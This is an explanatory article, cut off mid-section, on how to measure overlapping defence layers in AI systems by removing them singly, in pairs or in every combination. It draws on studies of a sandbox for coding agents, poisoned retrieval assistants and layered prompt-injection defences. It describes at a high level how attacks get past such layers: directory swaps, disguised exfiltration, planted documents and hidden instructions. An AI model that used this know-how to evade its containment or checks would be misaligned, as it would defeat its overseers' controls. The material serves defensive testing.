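# Overlapping defences: what removing one of them exposes, and how to credit the pair

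## When two defences stop the same attack

Developers of AI systems rarely rely on one defence. They filter the model's inputs, train the model to refuse, run a classifier over its answers, confine its programs to a sandbox (which limits the files and networks they can reach) and ask a human to approve the riskier actions. Security engineers call each defence a layer, and using several layers defence in depth. Two layers overlap when some attacks would fail against either one alone.

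To measure what a layer contributes, a tester normally switches it off, reruns a set of attacks and counts how many newly succeed. When two layers stop the same attacks, switching off either one adds none of those attacks to the count, because the other still stops them. Judged by this test, both layers look useless, and a team short of money or computing time might drop both and let all of those attacks through. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, found such a pair in a system that confines AI coding agents (models that read, write and run code on a user's machine). Removing either protection alone let no additional attack succeed, while removing both let one succeed.

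Both zeros are correct, but each measures only what happens if one layer fails and the others keep working, not everything that layer can stop.

### Catches, misses and cut sets

A layer catches an attack if it would stop that attack, even if the attack never reaches it. Otherwise, the layer misses the attack. Components that only work together count as one layer. For example, a classifier's flag stops nothing until a person acts on it, so the classifier and the person are one layer.

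An attack class is a group of attacks that reach the same goal by the same kind of route, such as stealing a password by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. Within a class, or across a whole test set, an attack is a sole catch if exactly one layer in the system would stop it, a shared catch if two or more layers would each stop it alone, and a joint miss if none of the layers under discussion would stop it.

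Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on a system with two layers of defence. Layer A stops 12 of them, and layer B stops 10, including 8 that layer A also stops.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A misses | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A has 4 sole catches and B has 2. They have 8 shared catches and 6 joint misses, so 6 of the 20 attacks (30 per cent) succeed with every defence on. Removing A exposes 4 more attacks, removing B exposes 2 more, and removing both exposes 14. The two single removals add up to only 6 because neither exposes the 8 shared catches.

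In this example, each layer scores above zero. But suppose the 8 shared catches all belong to one attack class, such as password theft, and the tester reports results by class. For password theft, removing either A or B alone exposes nothing, but removing both exposes all 8 attacks.

In fault tree analysis, engineers trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, called cut sets. A cut set is minimal if removing any failure from it means it is no longer a cut set (Vatn, 2011, *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry, *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, includes human failures as well as component failures. Applied to defences, a minimal cut set is a set of layers whose joint loss lets an attack through, where restoring any one of them stops the attack again.

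For A's 4 sole catches the minimal cut set is A by itself, and for B's 2 it is B. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, an overview from the engineering society, describes a cut set with one member as a single point of failure. For the 8 shared catches the minimal cut set is the pair. A test that only ever switches off one layer at a time finds the cut sets of size one and no others, however many attacks the tester runs. (For the 6 joint misses no layer has to fail at all.)

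So far, each layer has been treated as always catching a particular attack or always missing it, but real layers are less consistent. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) objects to choosing intrusion detectors from lists of the attacks that each one "covers", because a detector has some probability of missing any particular attack. The 20-attack example is the extreme case in which every such probability is 0 or 1. This makes the counts easy to follow, and the general formulas for uncertain catches build on the same four cells.

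### Two reasons to add a layer

Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, traces defence in depth to the trench warfare of the First World War and dates its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s. In a 1957 report, the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The modern US regulator, the NRC, defines the approach in *Defense in depth* as using independent and redundant layers so that a plant never relies exclusively on one, however robust. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite Google DeepMind and OpenAI as AI developers that also appeal to the idea.

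People recommend defence in depth for two purposes, often in the same paragraph. One is coverage, where a new layer stops attacks that the existing layers miss. The other is backup, where a new layer stops attacks that an existing layer already stops, in case that layer is lost.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, presents layers as complements, each aimed at a different failure mode. For example, a guardrail that checks an agent's actions cannot fully undo the effect of poisoned data that the agent took in earlier. Layers of this kind are easy to test. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, a system that monitors AI agents on shared supercomputers, and switched off four of its checks in turn: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, correlation of activity across agents, and signatures of known malicious instructions. Each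 time, detection fell from four attacks out of four to three, and the attack that got through was the one that matched the missing check. Each attack was caught by only one check, so the four single removals together accounted for everything the system had stopped.

That result is clearer than most systems would give, partly by design. The test had one attack per class, and Li and colleagues ran it in a controlled setting because the overlapping checks in the deployed system would have obscured the result.

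*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that AI developers use several layers so that if one fails, another is there as backup. Drouin illustrates the engineering behind this with pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps instead of one. Independence means giving them separate pipes and compartments. Diversity means driving some with motors and others with steam, so that a single fault is less likely to stop them all. The benefit of extra layers depends on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai consider ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is no better than having a single protection.

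A tester who removes a layer that alone stops some attacks will see those attacks get through. Removing a pure backup has no visible effect unless its partner is removed too, because the partner stops the same attacks. The backup can still be worth having, just as a spare pump can be worth the money even if it sits unused for years.

Overlap is not good in itself. If A still catches 12 of the 20 attacks and B still catches 10, but they share only 2 catches instead of 8, together they stop all 20. If A fails, 10 attacks succeed, and if B fails, 8 succeed, just as in the original example. By simple count, the pair with less overlap is never worse, and it stops 6 more attacks when both layers work. Yet single removal makes it look more fragile, because removing A now exposes 10 attacks instead of 4. The increase comes entirely from those 6 extra attacks.

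Littlewood and Strigini give similar advice. They want each successive layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others, and they warn that the two best detectors on a ranked list may not make the best pair. Backup is worthwhile when the attacks covered by two layers are much worse than the attacks left open, since few operators would rely on a single defence against a catastrophic attack in order to stop six minor ones.

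### Side by side and in sequence

How the layers are arranged affects what anyone can observe about them. Some layers work in parallel, meaning each receives every input. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, several intrusion detectors watch the same network traffic, and the system treats a threat as present if at least one of them reports it. When two detectors catch the same attack, both report it, so comparing their records shows the overlap.

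Other layers work in sequence, and a later layer receives only what the earlier ones let pass. If A comes before B in the original example, all 20 attacks reach A, which stops 12. The remaining 8 reach B, which stops 2, and 6 get through. B's recorded rate is 2 out of 8, or 25 per cent, although B would have stopped 10 of the 20 by itself. If B comes first, it stops 10 and leaves 10 for A, which stops 4. A's recorded rate is then 40 per cent, although it would have stopped 60 per cent of the full set. The order changes only these recorded rates. The same 14 attacks fail either way, and removing A still exposes 4.

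For the password-theft class the effect is total. If A stands in front, none of the 8 attacks ever reaches B, and B has no record of password theft at all. It then looks idle in the removal test and idle in daily operation. (The arithmetic assumes that A only blocks or passes. A filter that rewrites its input hands B a different attack, and B's verdict may change with it.)

A layer's position can also prevent it from overlapping with others, even when its description suggests that it would. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model a question-answering assistant with several layers and calculate what share of attacks would survive as each is added. The rates are illustrative assumptions, not evidence about real products, but the structure is instructive. When a user types malicious instructions directly, the model's own training,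 a classifier on the input and a filter on the output may each stop the attack, and the surviving share falls from 40 per cent with the model alone to 6 per cent with all three. When the instructions arrive inside a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier hardly helps, because it never receives the document. Adding it to the model reduces the surviving share only from 80 per cent to 76 per cent. None of these three layers stops the assistant from retrieving documents that the user has no right to read, so access control on the documents is the only defence against that attack.

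### Safety charts and the decisions behind them

Findings like these usually appear in a safety chart, a table or diagram that shows which attack classes each layer stops, though the formats vary. Commey lists five kinds of gap that attackers exploit in coding agents, along with the mechanism that closes each one and the test attacks that exercise it. Darapaneni and colleagues map ten common vulnerabilities of language-model applications to the main controls and the relevant provisions of European and Indian law. Dung and Mai set seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail.

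*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) contains a chart rating six countermeasures against nine threats, for systems in which AI agents connect to tools and to one another. The ratings are expert judgement, but the chart sets the minimum scope of a quarterly exercise in which testers attack the system, and it contributes to the technical documentation that Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires. An engineer might use such a chart to decide which layers to keep or remove, a manager to decide what to fund, and an auditor or regulator to decide whether to certify the system.

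Defensive layers can block legitimate work, so a layer with a measured benefit of zero is an obvious candidate for removal. In the illustrative model from Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests. One of Commey's two overlapping protections forbids programs to start other programs, so a software build that needs to do this fails.

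In the 20-attack example, if a chart scores each layer by what gets through when that layer alone is removed, A and B both get zero for password theft. The team that runs A might then retire it, and the team that runs B might do the same. Retiring either layer was defensible while the other was in place, but retiring both lets 8 attacks through. Scoring each layer by everything it can stop avoids the zeros but counts some attacks twice: across the full set, A gets 12 and B gets 10, a total of 22 for a system that stops 14 attacks.

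A single number per layer cannot show both what removing the layer exposes and how much credit it deserves. A tester can measure exposure by removing one or more layers and seeing which attacks then succeed. In the example, 4 succeed without A, 2 without B and 14 without either. On any reasonable account, A gets credit for stopping four of the 14 and B for stopping two. Either layer alone would stop the other eight, so no experiment can assign them to A or B, and dividing them requires choosing a rule.

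## What removing one layer, or both, can show in theory

Let E(S) be the number of attacks that newly succeed when a tester switches off only the layers in the set S. E(A) is the number when layer A alone is off, and E(AB) is the number when A and B are both off. Assume for now that whether a layer stops an attack doesn't depend on which other layers are on.

E(A) then equals A's sole catches and E(B) equals B's, while E(AB) also includes the shared catches. Subtraction leaves the overlap:

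E(AB) − E(A) − E(B) = shared catches

In the 20-attack example, 14 − 4 − 2 = 8. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction term, the amount by which a joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. If the system has a third layer C, the term includes only the attacks that A and B both stop and C misses, because C still stops the others.

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks use the same subtraction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model must finish a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three components help to write the correct name. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup components compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as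 the sum of the separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also extend the term to larger sets. For three layers it becomes

E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

and, if the layers block independently, it counts the attacks that all three would stop. No paired removal exposes any of these, because the third layer is always still there. So paired removal has the same blind spot as single removal, one step further up.

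### Layers that need each other

Suppose a detector flags attacks, a blocker stops whatever the detector flags, and together they stop 10 attacks. Removing the detector, the blocker, or both lets the same 10 attacks through. The two single removals add up to 20, although the system stops only 10, and the interaction term is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

A count of shared catches cannot be negative, so a negative result proves that the two components do not block independently. Under the definitions used here, the detector and the blocker are one layer, but a tester working from a list of components may not know which of them depend on each other. A negative result can reveal such a dependence.

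It does not always appear, though. Suppose A and B back each other up on 6 attacks and need each other for 6 more. Then E(A) = 6, E(B) = 6 and E(AB) = 12, and the interaction term is zero, exactly as for two layers that have nothing to do with each other. The totals have cancelled. A tester who keeps the result for each attack avoids this. For an attack that the full system stops, the usual patterns are:

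| Succeeds without A | Succeeds without B | Succeeds without both | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Either A or B by itself |
| Yes | No | Yes | Only A |
| No | Yes | Yes | Only B |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A and B, but only together |
| No | No | No | Something else in the system |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the paired-removal column.

### Useless layers and hidden backups

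The same 8 password thefts could be tried against two versions of a system with three layers. In the first version, A and B would each stop all 8 and C would stop none. In the second, A and C would each stop all 8 and B would stop none. Removing any single layer lets no attacks through in either version, so a tester can't learn from single removals, however often they are repeated, whether B duplicates A's protection or stops nothing. Removing A and B together distinguishes the two versions, because all 8 attacks get through in the first and none in the second.

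Gong and colleagues prove a stronger version for neural networks. They show that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match in their activity, in how sensitive the output is to them, and in the effect of removing either one. The difference appears only after a researcher removes the component that the backup would replace.

With one extra run of the attacks, with every layer off, a tester can detect redundancy but not which layers overlap. The number of attacks this run exposes, minus the sum of the single-removal results, is the number that two or more layers would each stop. In both versions of the three-layer system, this number is 8 − 0 = 8.

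### Catching together and missing together

Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of two layers that judge the same inputs. An attack fails to be a shared catch when at least one of the layers misses it. The probability of that is p1 + p2 − P(both miss), because adding the two miss rates counts the joint misses twice. Therefore

P(both catch) = 1 − p1 − p2 + P(both miss)

In the 20-attack example, A misses 40 per cent, B misses 50 per cent and both miss 30 per cent. The share that both catch is therefore 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4, or 8 attacks out of 20.

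If the miss rates stay fixed, each additional shared catch brings one additional joint miss. When A misses 8 attacks and B misses 10, there can be from 0 to 8 joint misses, and there are always 2 more shared catches than joint misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of defences against prompts that trick a language model into harmful answers, write the joint miss rate in terms of the correlation ρ between the two layers' misses:

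P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If the layers missed attacks independently, ρ would be zero and both would miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, or 4 attacks. In the example both miss 6, which makes ρ about 0.41. Under independence, both layers would catch 6 attacks, but in the example both catch 8. The same correlation accounts for the two extra attacks that get through and the two extra that have a backup.

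Correlated layers can still be worth stacking. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it stops anything that the first one lets through. Here B stops 2 of the 8 attacks that A misses, which cuts the attack success rate from 40 per cent to 30 per cent.

Suppose the developer can pay to improve B so that it stops 4 more attacks. The developer could choose the 4 attacks that only A stops now, which would add redundancy, or 4 of the 6 that get past both, which would add coverage.

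| | Succeed with both on | E(A) | E(B) | E(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 6 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| B duplicates A's 4 sole catches | 6 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| B stops 4 of the joint misses | 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 |

The redundancy upgrade leaves the attack success rate unchanged and reduces A's single-removal score to zero. It still helps if A is lost, because 6 attacks then get through instead of 10. But the coverage upgrade gives the same protection. Without A, the attacks that get through are the ones B misses, and B misses 6 after either upgrade, regardless of how much it overlaps with A.

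The coverage upgrade also stops 4 more attacks on an ordinary day. Unless the attacks covered twice are much more harmful than those left open, redundancy is the better choice only if coverage costs more. It is plausible that coverage does cost more, since attacks that get past two layers may well be hard to stop.

### How many tests

A system with n layers has n ways to remove one layer, n(n − 1)/2 ways to remove two, and 2^n possible configurations in total, including the intact system and the one with every layer off. Ten layers give 10 single removals, 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. Twenty layers give 20, 190 and just over a million. Testers have to run the whole attack set for each configuration they test.

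*NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI operators in simulated control rooms, has ten guardrails that a tester can switch on or off. They allow fewer than the 1,024 configurations that ten independent switches would give, because some guardrails depend on others and one combines several defences.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads). In 16 of them, the developers assessed each layer's contribution by removing or isolating layers. Only one tested every subset. For coding agents, Commey ran 14 tests that each removed either one defence or two that overlap. This takes fewer tests than trying every subset, but the designer must know which defences overlap.

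A tester who knows which layer matters most can also save runs by switching that layer off, leaving it off, and repeating the single removals on the rest. This takes n − 1 further runs and finds every layer that is the sole remaining backup for some attack. Gong and colleagues did the equivalent in GPT-2 small, ranking 141 candidate components by how much their removal effect grew once the three main ones were gone. The ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Ranking by ordinary single removal scored 0.60. When they first removed the wrong three components, matched for the damage they caused, the score fell to 0.40, so the method depends heavily on the first choice.

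### One run in place of many

Most of these runs are redundant if each layer's verdict doesn't depend on what the other layers do. The tester can then run the attacks once, with every layer checking every input but blocking nothing, and record which layers would catch each attack. Removing a set of layers S exposes an attack exactly when at least one layer would catch it and every layer that would catch it is in S. Ten verdicts per attack replace runs of 1,024 configurations, and the tester can find E(S) for any S by counting the attacks that removing S exposes.

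When layers work in sequence, the tester has to pass later layers a copy of the inputs that earlier ones would have blocked, which is usually just an engineering chore. Testing is harder when layers change each other's inputs. The guardrails in *NRT-Bench* can allow, modify or block a message, and each records its decision with a reason. If one guardrail modifies a message, the log shows the next guardrail's verdict on the modified version. The tester also needs its verdict on the original, which it would have received if the first guardrail were off.

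Some layers give no verdict on whether to block. For example, one of the seven safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested is a standing instruction that primes the model to refuse, and another scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system, and warn that an estimate from one order does not transfer to another.

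Layers can also break each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) wrapped four defences around an AI agent's memory, each around the last. The defence that re-ranks stored items could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. This caused a crash, so the researchers noticed and fixed the problem before the reported runs, but they could have mistaken a silent failure for a valid result.

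Recording the intact system fails for a different reason when the backup is dormant. The backup components in GPT-2 small do little until the main ones are removed, so a record of the intact model would show them as idle. Similarly, a human reviewer may read more carefully after hearing that the automatic filter is down, and only removing the filter would reveal what that reviewer can do.

### When the attacker can cause several failures

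*Countermeasures Optimization in Multiple Fault-Injection Context* (Boespflug, Ene and colleagues, 2020) shows how much can be learned from a recorded run of a small security program when the conditions hold. The attacker in the study causes faults, which are disturbances that make a running program take the wrong branch at a test. One program verifies a smart card's PIN, and the attacker wants to get in with a wrong one. Developers protect such programs with extra checks, for example by repeating a test and shutting the card down if the results disagree.

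The researchers used a tool that explores the possible routes through a program with up to one, two or three faults. When a check fired, the tool recorded it and continued as if the check were absent, so each attack came with a list of all the checks that would have stopped it. They called a check inactive if no attack triggered it, necessary if some attack triggered only that check, and repetitive otherwise. They then searched for the smallest set of checks that would still stop every attack the tool had found.

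The PIN program with repeated tests had 11 checks. Against an attacker limited to two faults, 2 were inactive, 2 were necessary and 7 were repetitive. Removing any one of the nine inactive or repetitive checks on its own would therefore show no effect. But only 7 checks could be removed together, and deleting all nine would let attacks back in.

How many checks could go depended on the number of faults. These are four of the eleven combinations of program and protection in the study:

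| Program and protection | Checks | Removable, 1 fault | Up to 2 faults | Up to 3 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN verification, repeated tests | 11 | 72% | 63% | 18% |
| PIN verification, step counters | 31 | 93% | 93% | 32% |
| AES encryption, repeated tests | 8 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firmware updater, repeated tests | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The removable share did not rise in any of the eleven as the attacker gained faults. It couldn't have, because the attacks with up to three faults include all those with up to two, and the remaining checks have to stop the new attacks as well. With more faults, the attacker can also disable the checks themselves, so a check that only duplicates another against a one-fault attacker may be the only defence left when the other is disabled.

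More generally, if each of k layers would stop an attack on its own, the system still stops it after losing any k − 1 of them. The value of a backup therefore depends on how many layers the attacker can disable.

The share of checks that can be removed also depends on the attacker's goal. In a separate comparison on the PIN program, 83 per cent of the checks were removable at one fault when the goal was to log in with a wrong PIN. When Boespflug and colleagues dropped the goal and counted every run that triggered a check, only 18 per cent were removable.

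### Assumptions that can fail

The checks that Boespflug and colleagues used only evaluated a condition and shut the card down. Layers in AI systems often do more, so removing them has side effects. Switching off a classifier may also switch off the rule that sends it doubtful inputs, or the default that blocks whatever it leaves unresolved. In the gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined, switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. In neural networks, deleting a component can instead understate how much it mattered, because later components adjust to its absence, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

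The formulas also assume that adding a layer never helps the attacker. Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues (2023), in *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections*, warn that added checks increase the attack surface, since an attacker can inject faults into the new code too. In their example, a single fault can defeat an unprotected function that compares two PINs. With extra checks, each of the original attacks needs twice as many faults. This helps against an attacker who can inject only a few faults, but with up to eight faults, the tool found five successful attacks on each version. One of the added checks contributed nothing at any number of faults up to eight.

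For this reason, they call a hardened program more robust up to n faults only if its running total of attacks is no higher than the original's at every step up to n. A program can meet this condition for n faults and fail it for n + 1. A removal test reveals a harmful layer when an attack succeeds with only A switched off but fails with both A and B switched off, because B must then be helping the attack when A is off.

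Finally, every count depends on the attack set. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that looks for improbable text and a separate guard model that judges whether a prompt is harmful. On 100 harmful requests with the same machine-generated suffix attached, the filter blocked all of them and the guard blocked 98, so the two layers were almost entirely redundant on these attacks. On 100 fluently worded attacks, the guard blocked 96 and the filter blocked none. A tester who used only the suffix attacks would report that the filter could replace the guard, which would leave the system open to attacks written in ordinary sentences.

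A small attack set adds sampling error. If a tester draws 20 attacks at random from a larger population, removes a layer and sees no new successes, the removal could still expose up to 14 per cent of that population, at 95 per cent confidence.

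## Experiments that remove layers from AI systems

Commey built Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) to contain a coding agent that an attacker already controls. The agent runs in a sealed process, the cell, and can do little except send requests to a trusted program called the broker. The broker works out which file, program or network address a request would really reach. It then carries out the request, refuses it or holds it for a human reviewer. Any program the broker starts for the agent runs in a separate execution sandbox.

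The test suite has 74 scripted attacks. For each one, a checker looks for evidence that the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a stolen password in a server's log, instead of relying on the broker's report. All 74 attacks succeed with no defences, and 2 succeed with the full system, both by sending out a secret in disguised form to an address that the policy allows. The system blocks 58 of the other 72 and holds 14 for review. Commey then switched off 12 defences one at a time, and two pairs of defences together.

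| Switched off | What it does | Attacks that newly succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tier | Holds sensitive requests for a human | 18 |
| Path rules in the sandbox | Keep programs away from sensitive files in the workspace | 7 |
| Resolved classification | Judges a request by the file it reaches, not the name it gives | 5 |
| Authentication | Checks who sent a request | 3 |
| Strict egress | Limits requests to approved network destinations | 3 |
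| Execution sandbox | Confines the programs that the agent starts | 2 |
| Freshness | Rejects repeated requests | 2 |
| Full-request scan | Looks for secrets in every part of an outgoing message | 2 |
| Object-bound approvals | Tie an approval to the exact item that the human reviewed | 2 |
| Version-control guard | Restricts what the version-control program, git, may do | 1 |
| Descriptor walk | Follows a file path one folder at a time | 0 |
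| Ban on process creation | Stops programs from starting other programs | 0 |
| Version-control guard and execution sandbox | | 5 |
| Descriptor walk and ban on process creation | | 1 |

The descriptor walk and the ban on process creation both protect against a directory swap, in which the attacker replaces a folder after the broker has checked it, so that the agent reads files outside its workspace. The walk detects when a folder has become a link to somewhere else. The ban stops the agent from leaving a program running in the background to make the swap.

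Because a swap depends on timing, Commey repeated this attack ten times in each configuration. It succeeded in all ten trials with both defences off, and in none with only the walk off, only the ban off, or both on.

That contrast is far too large to be chance, but ten trials can't show that either defence always works alone. The exact 95 per cent interval for 0 out of 10 runs up to about 31 per cent. (The one-sided limit, used earlier for 20 attacks, is 26 per cent.) That uncertainty is acceptable if an operator keeps both defences, but anyone planning to drop one would want many more trials.

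The zero recorded for the ban also depends on which attacks the suite includes. When the broker writes a file, it checks the folder in one step and replaces the file in another. Commey explains that this is safe only because the broker handles one request at a time and no program started by the agent is still running. The ban guarantees the second condition. The repeated trials covered swaps during reading, so they don't test whether the ban is the only defence against a swap during writing. An operator who removed the ban to allow software builds would find no warning of this risk in the table.

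The version-control guard and the execution sandbox overlap only partly. Removing the guard exposes one attack, removing the sandbox exposes two, and removing both exposes five. The five include all three attacks that succeed after a single removal, so the other two are shared catches, which matches the subtraction in the previous section. One of these two makes git run the attacker's command, and the other makes git damage a file outside the workspace.

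### Removing a part exposes more than removing the whole

Removing the whole execution sandbox exposes two attacks, but removing only its path rules exposes seven. Removing a layer must therefore do more than take away its protection.

Removing the path rules exposes seven attacks that removing the whole sandbox does not, because the broker allows interpreters only while the execution sandbox is active. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so no check on the wording of a request can make it safe. All seven attacks use a script for the Python interpreter. When only the path rules are off, the script runs and reaches files that the rules would have protected, but when the whole sandbox is off, the broker does not start Python.

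At least 17 of the 74 attacks need a Python script, and all 17 fail when the sandbox is off. The detailed results show the refusal in one of these attacks, where a script disguises a file of secrets and the agent then asks to read it. The full system holds the request for review. Without the sandbox, the script can't run, so the outcome changes from "held" to "blocked".

Removing the sandbox therefore mainly makes the system less useful. With all its layers on, the system completes 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files and running tests, and with the sandbox off it completes 35. The sandbox's score of 2 is the effect of replacing it with a refusal to run interpreters. Commey did not test the system with the sandbox off and Python still allowed, which would be needed to show what the sandbox itself stops.

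The same refusal also affects the paired removal, whose five successes, including the two shared catches, all come from attacks that work without Python. The sandbox and the version-control guard may overlap on Python attacks too, but the test could not detect that overlap.

### The attacks that no removal exposed

Across the 12 single removals, there are 45 newly successful attacks, but only 37 are distinct. Seven are counted more than once because stopping them takes several defences working together. For example, when the agent asks for a secrets file under a harmless name, resolved classification recognises the file and the approval tier holds the request. Removing either one lets the attack through. By the definition used here, the two are a single layer for that attack, although the table lists them in separate rows.

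The two paired removals expose three further attacks. Commey also ran the broker without the cell around the agent, and all ten attacks in which the agent bypasses the broker succeeded. One of those ten had already succeeded when the approval tier was removed. Altogether, these tests expose 49 of the 72 attacks that the full system stops. No removal exposed the other 23: 9 on the file system, 11 through program execution, 2 on the network and 1 on approvals.

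All 74 attacks succeed against an undefended agent, so something in ZTAC must be stopping those 23. A defence that stayed on throughout probably stops some of them. For instance, none of the 12 switches appears to turn off the basic rule that requests must stay inside the workspace. Others may face two or more defences that nobody removed together.

One of the 23 attacks shows clear signs of a backup defence. The agent builds a fake repository containing a malicious setting and then runs git inside it. The full system holds the attack for review, but when the approval tier is off, the system blocks it instead. The attack fails either way, so a table of successes alone would have hidden the second defence. Commey also recorded how each attack failed, which is enough to reveal that defence without any paired removal.

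Twelve defences make 66 pairs, and Commey tested 2. Two of the rest combine the sandbox with one of its own parts (the path rules or the ban on process creation), so testing them would add nothing, which leaves 62. A tester could run only the 23 unexplained attacks with each pair removed, because an attack that succeeds after one defence is removed should normally still succeed when a second is removed too. That would take 1,426 runs, somewhat more than the 1,036 in the 14 published removal tests.

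The two tested pairs were not a random sample. Commey describes the ban on process creation as a second, independent measure against the directory swap, so that overlap was deliberate. Testing every pair would be most useful for finding accidental overlaps, which are harder to guess.

The counts also don't estimate risk. The suite runs one script for each trick that Commey thought of or found in published incidents, all on one small Python project. While building the suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. The approval tier's 18 also depends on reviewers. The test counts a held request as stopped, but in practice a reviewer must then reject it, and Commey did not study how often reviewers would.

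### Testing every combination of three layers

When a system has only three layers of defence, a tester can run all eight combinations, which statisticians call a full factorial design. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used this design on an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. The assistant draws on passages from official documents and on a graph, which is a network of facts extracted automatically from those documents. The attacker plants false documents to make the assistant give a wrong value, such as the wrong width for an escape stair.

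The retrieval filter discards passages from documents not on an approved list. The graph check deletes facts that contradict a table of known values. The answer check uses a second model to compare each answer with its cited evidence, and withholds the answer if the evidence doesn't confirm it. Each configuration received the same 72 poisoned questions three times.

| Layers on | Attack success | Refused | Answered correctly |
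|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Retrieval filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval filter and answer check | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0.0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

The retrieval filter alone raises the assistant's accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 percentage points. It adds only 14.8 points when the answer check is already on, and 9.7 when both other layers are. A study that added or removed one layer at a time would have reported one of these numbers without making clear whether it measured the filter's effect alone or its effect alongside other layers.

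These gains are in correct answers, though, and the rate of correct answers can fall along with the rate of successful attacks. An attack succeeds only if the assistant gives the attacker's value and leaves out the right one, so a refusal counts as both a failed attack and a wrong answer. The answer check can therefore cut attack success from 15.7 per cent to 4.6 per cent while also cutting correct answers from 42.1 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

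With the graph check off, none of the 216 attempts succeed against the retrieval filter and answer check together. Removing only the filter lets 10 succeed, removing only the answer check lets 5 succeed, and removing both lets 34 succeed. The two layers therefore overlap on about 19 of the 34 attempts, which either layer would have stopped alone. The figure is approximate because the model's answers varied between repeats.

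The two layers do not back each other up equally well. If the answer check failed, the filter would still stop most attacks, and the system would still answer most questions. If the filter failed, the answer check would keep most of the wrong values from users, but mainly by refusing to answer. It also refuses honest questions, and the configurations with an answer check lost between 58 and 74 points of accuracy on questions that nobody had poisoned.

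The graph check changes the share of correct answers by between −2.8 and +2.8 points, depending on which other layers are on. The undefended system's results varied more than that between repeats. The graph check makes no measurable difference even when both other layers are off, so on this attack it isn't a hidden backup for either of them. The paper gives two reasons. The check's table of known values covers only about half the questions, and the planted documents made false claims about where a rule applies instead of contradicting a number in the table.

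He concludes that the layers interact too strongly for anyone to state each one's contribution. This is true if the contribution has to be a single number, but the experiment does measure each layer's effect in every combination, which is more useful to an operator deciding what to switch off. The evidence comes from only one system, one model and one set of poisoned documents.

### Complementary or redundant?

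*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) also tests every combination of three layers. The chatbot answers customers' questions from a library of documents. The attacks are hidden or open instructions meant to override the operator's rules, and they arrive either in the customer's message or in a document the chatbot retrieves.

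An input screen looks for attacks in the message. A context layer labels each piece of text by its source, tells the model not to obey instructions from less trusted sources, and scans retrieved documents. An output audit checks the answer before the customer sees it. Ahmed and colleagues ran 284 test attacks on three language models and averaged the results.

The middle column of the table below gives their measurements. The right-hand column uses the exposure formulas from the previous section to estimate the percentage of all attacks that any one of those layers would stop alone, but no other layer would.

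| Layers | Attack success with only these on | Stopped by each of these and no others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| Input screen | 44.2% | 11.1 |
| Context layer | 51.8% | 15.4 |
| Output audit | 38.6% | 20.2 |
| Input screen and context layer | 31.5% | 0.8 |
| Input screen and output audit | 26.7% | 9.2 |
| Context layer and output audit | 22.4% | −2.7 |
| All three | 11.3% | 6.1 |

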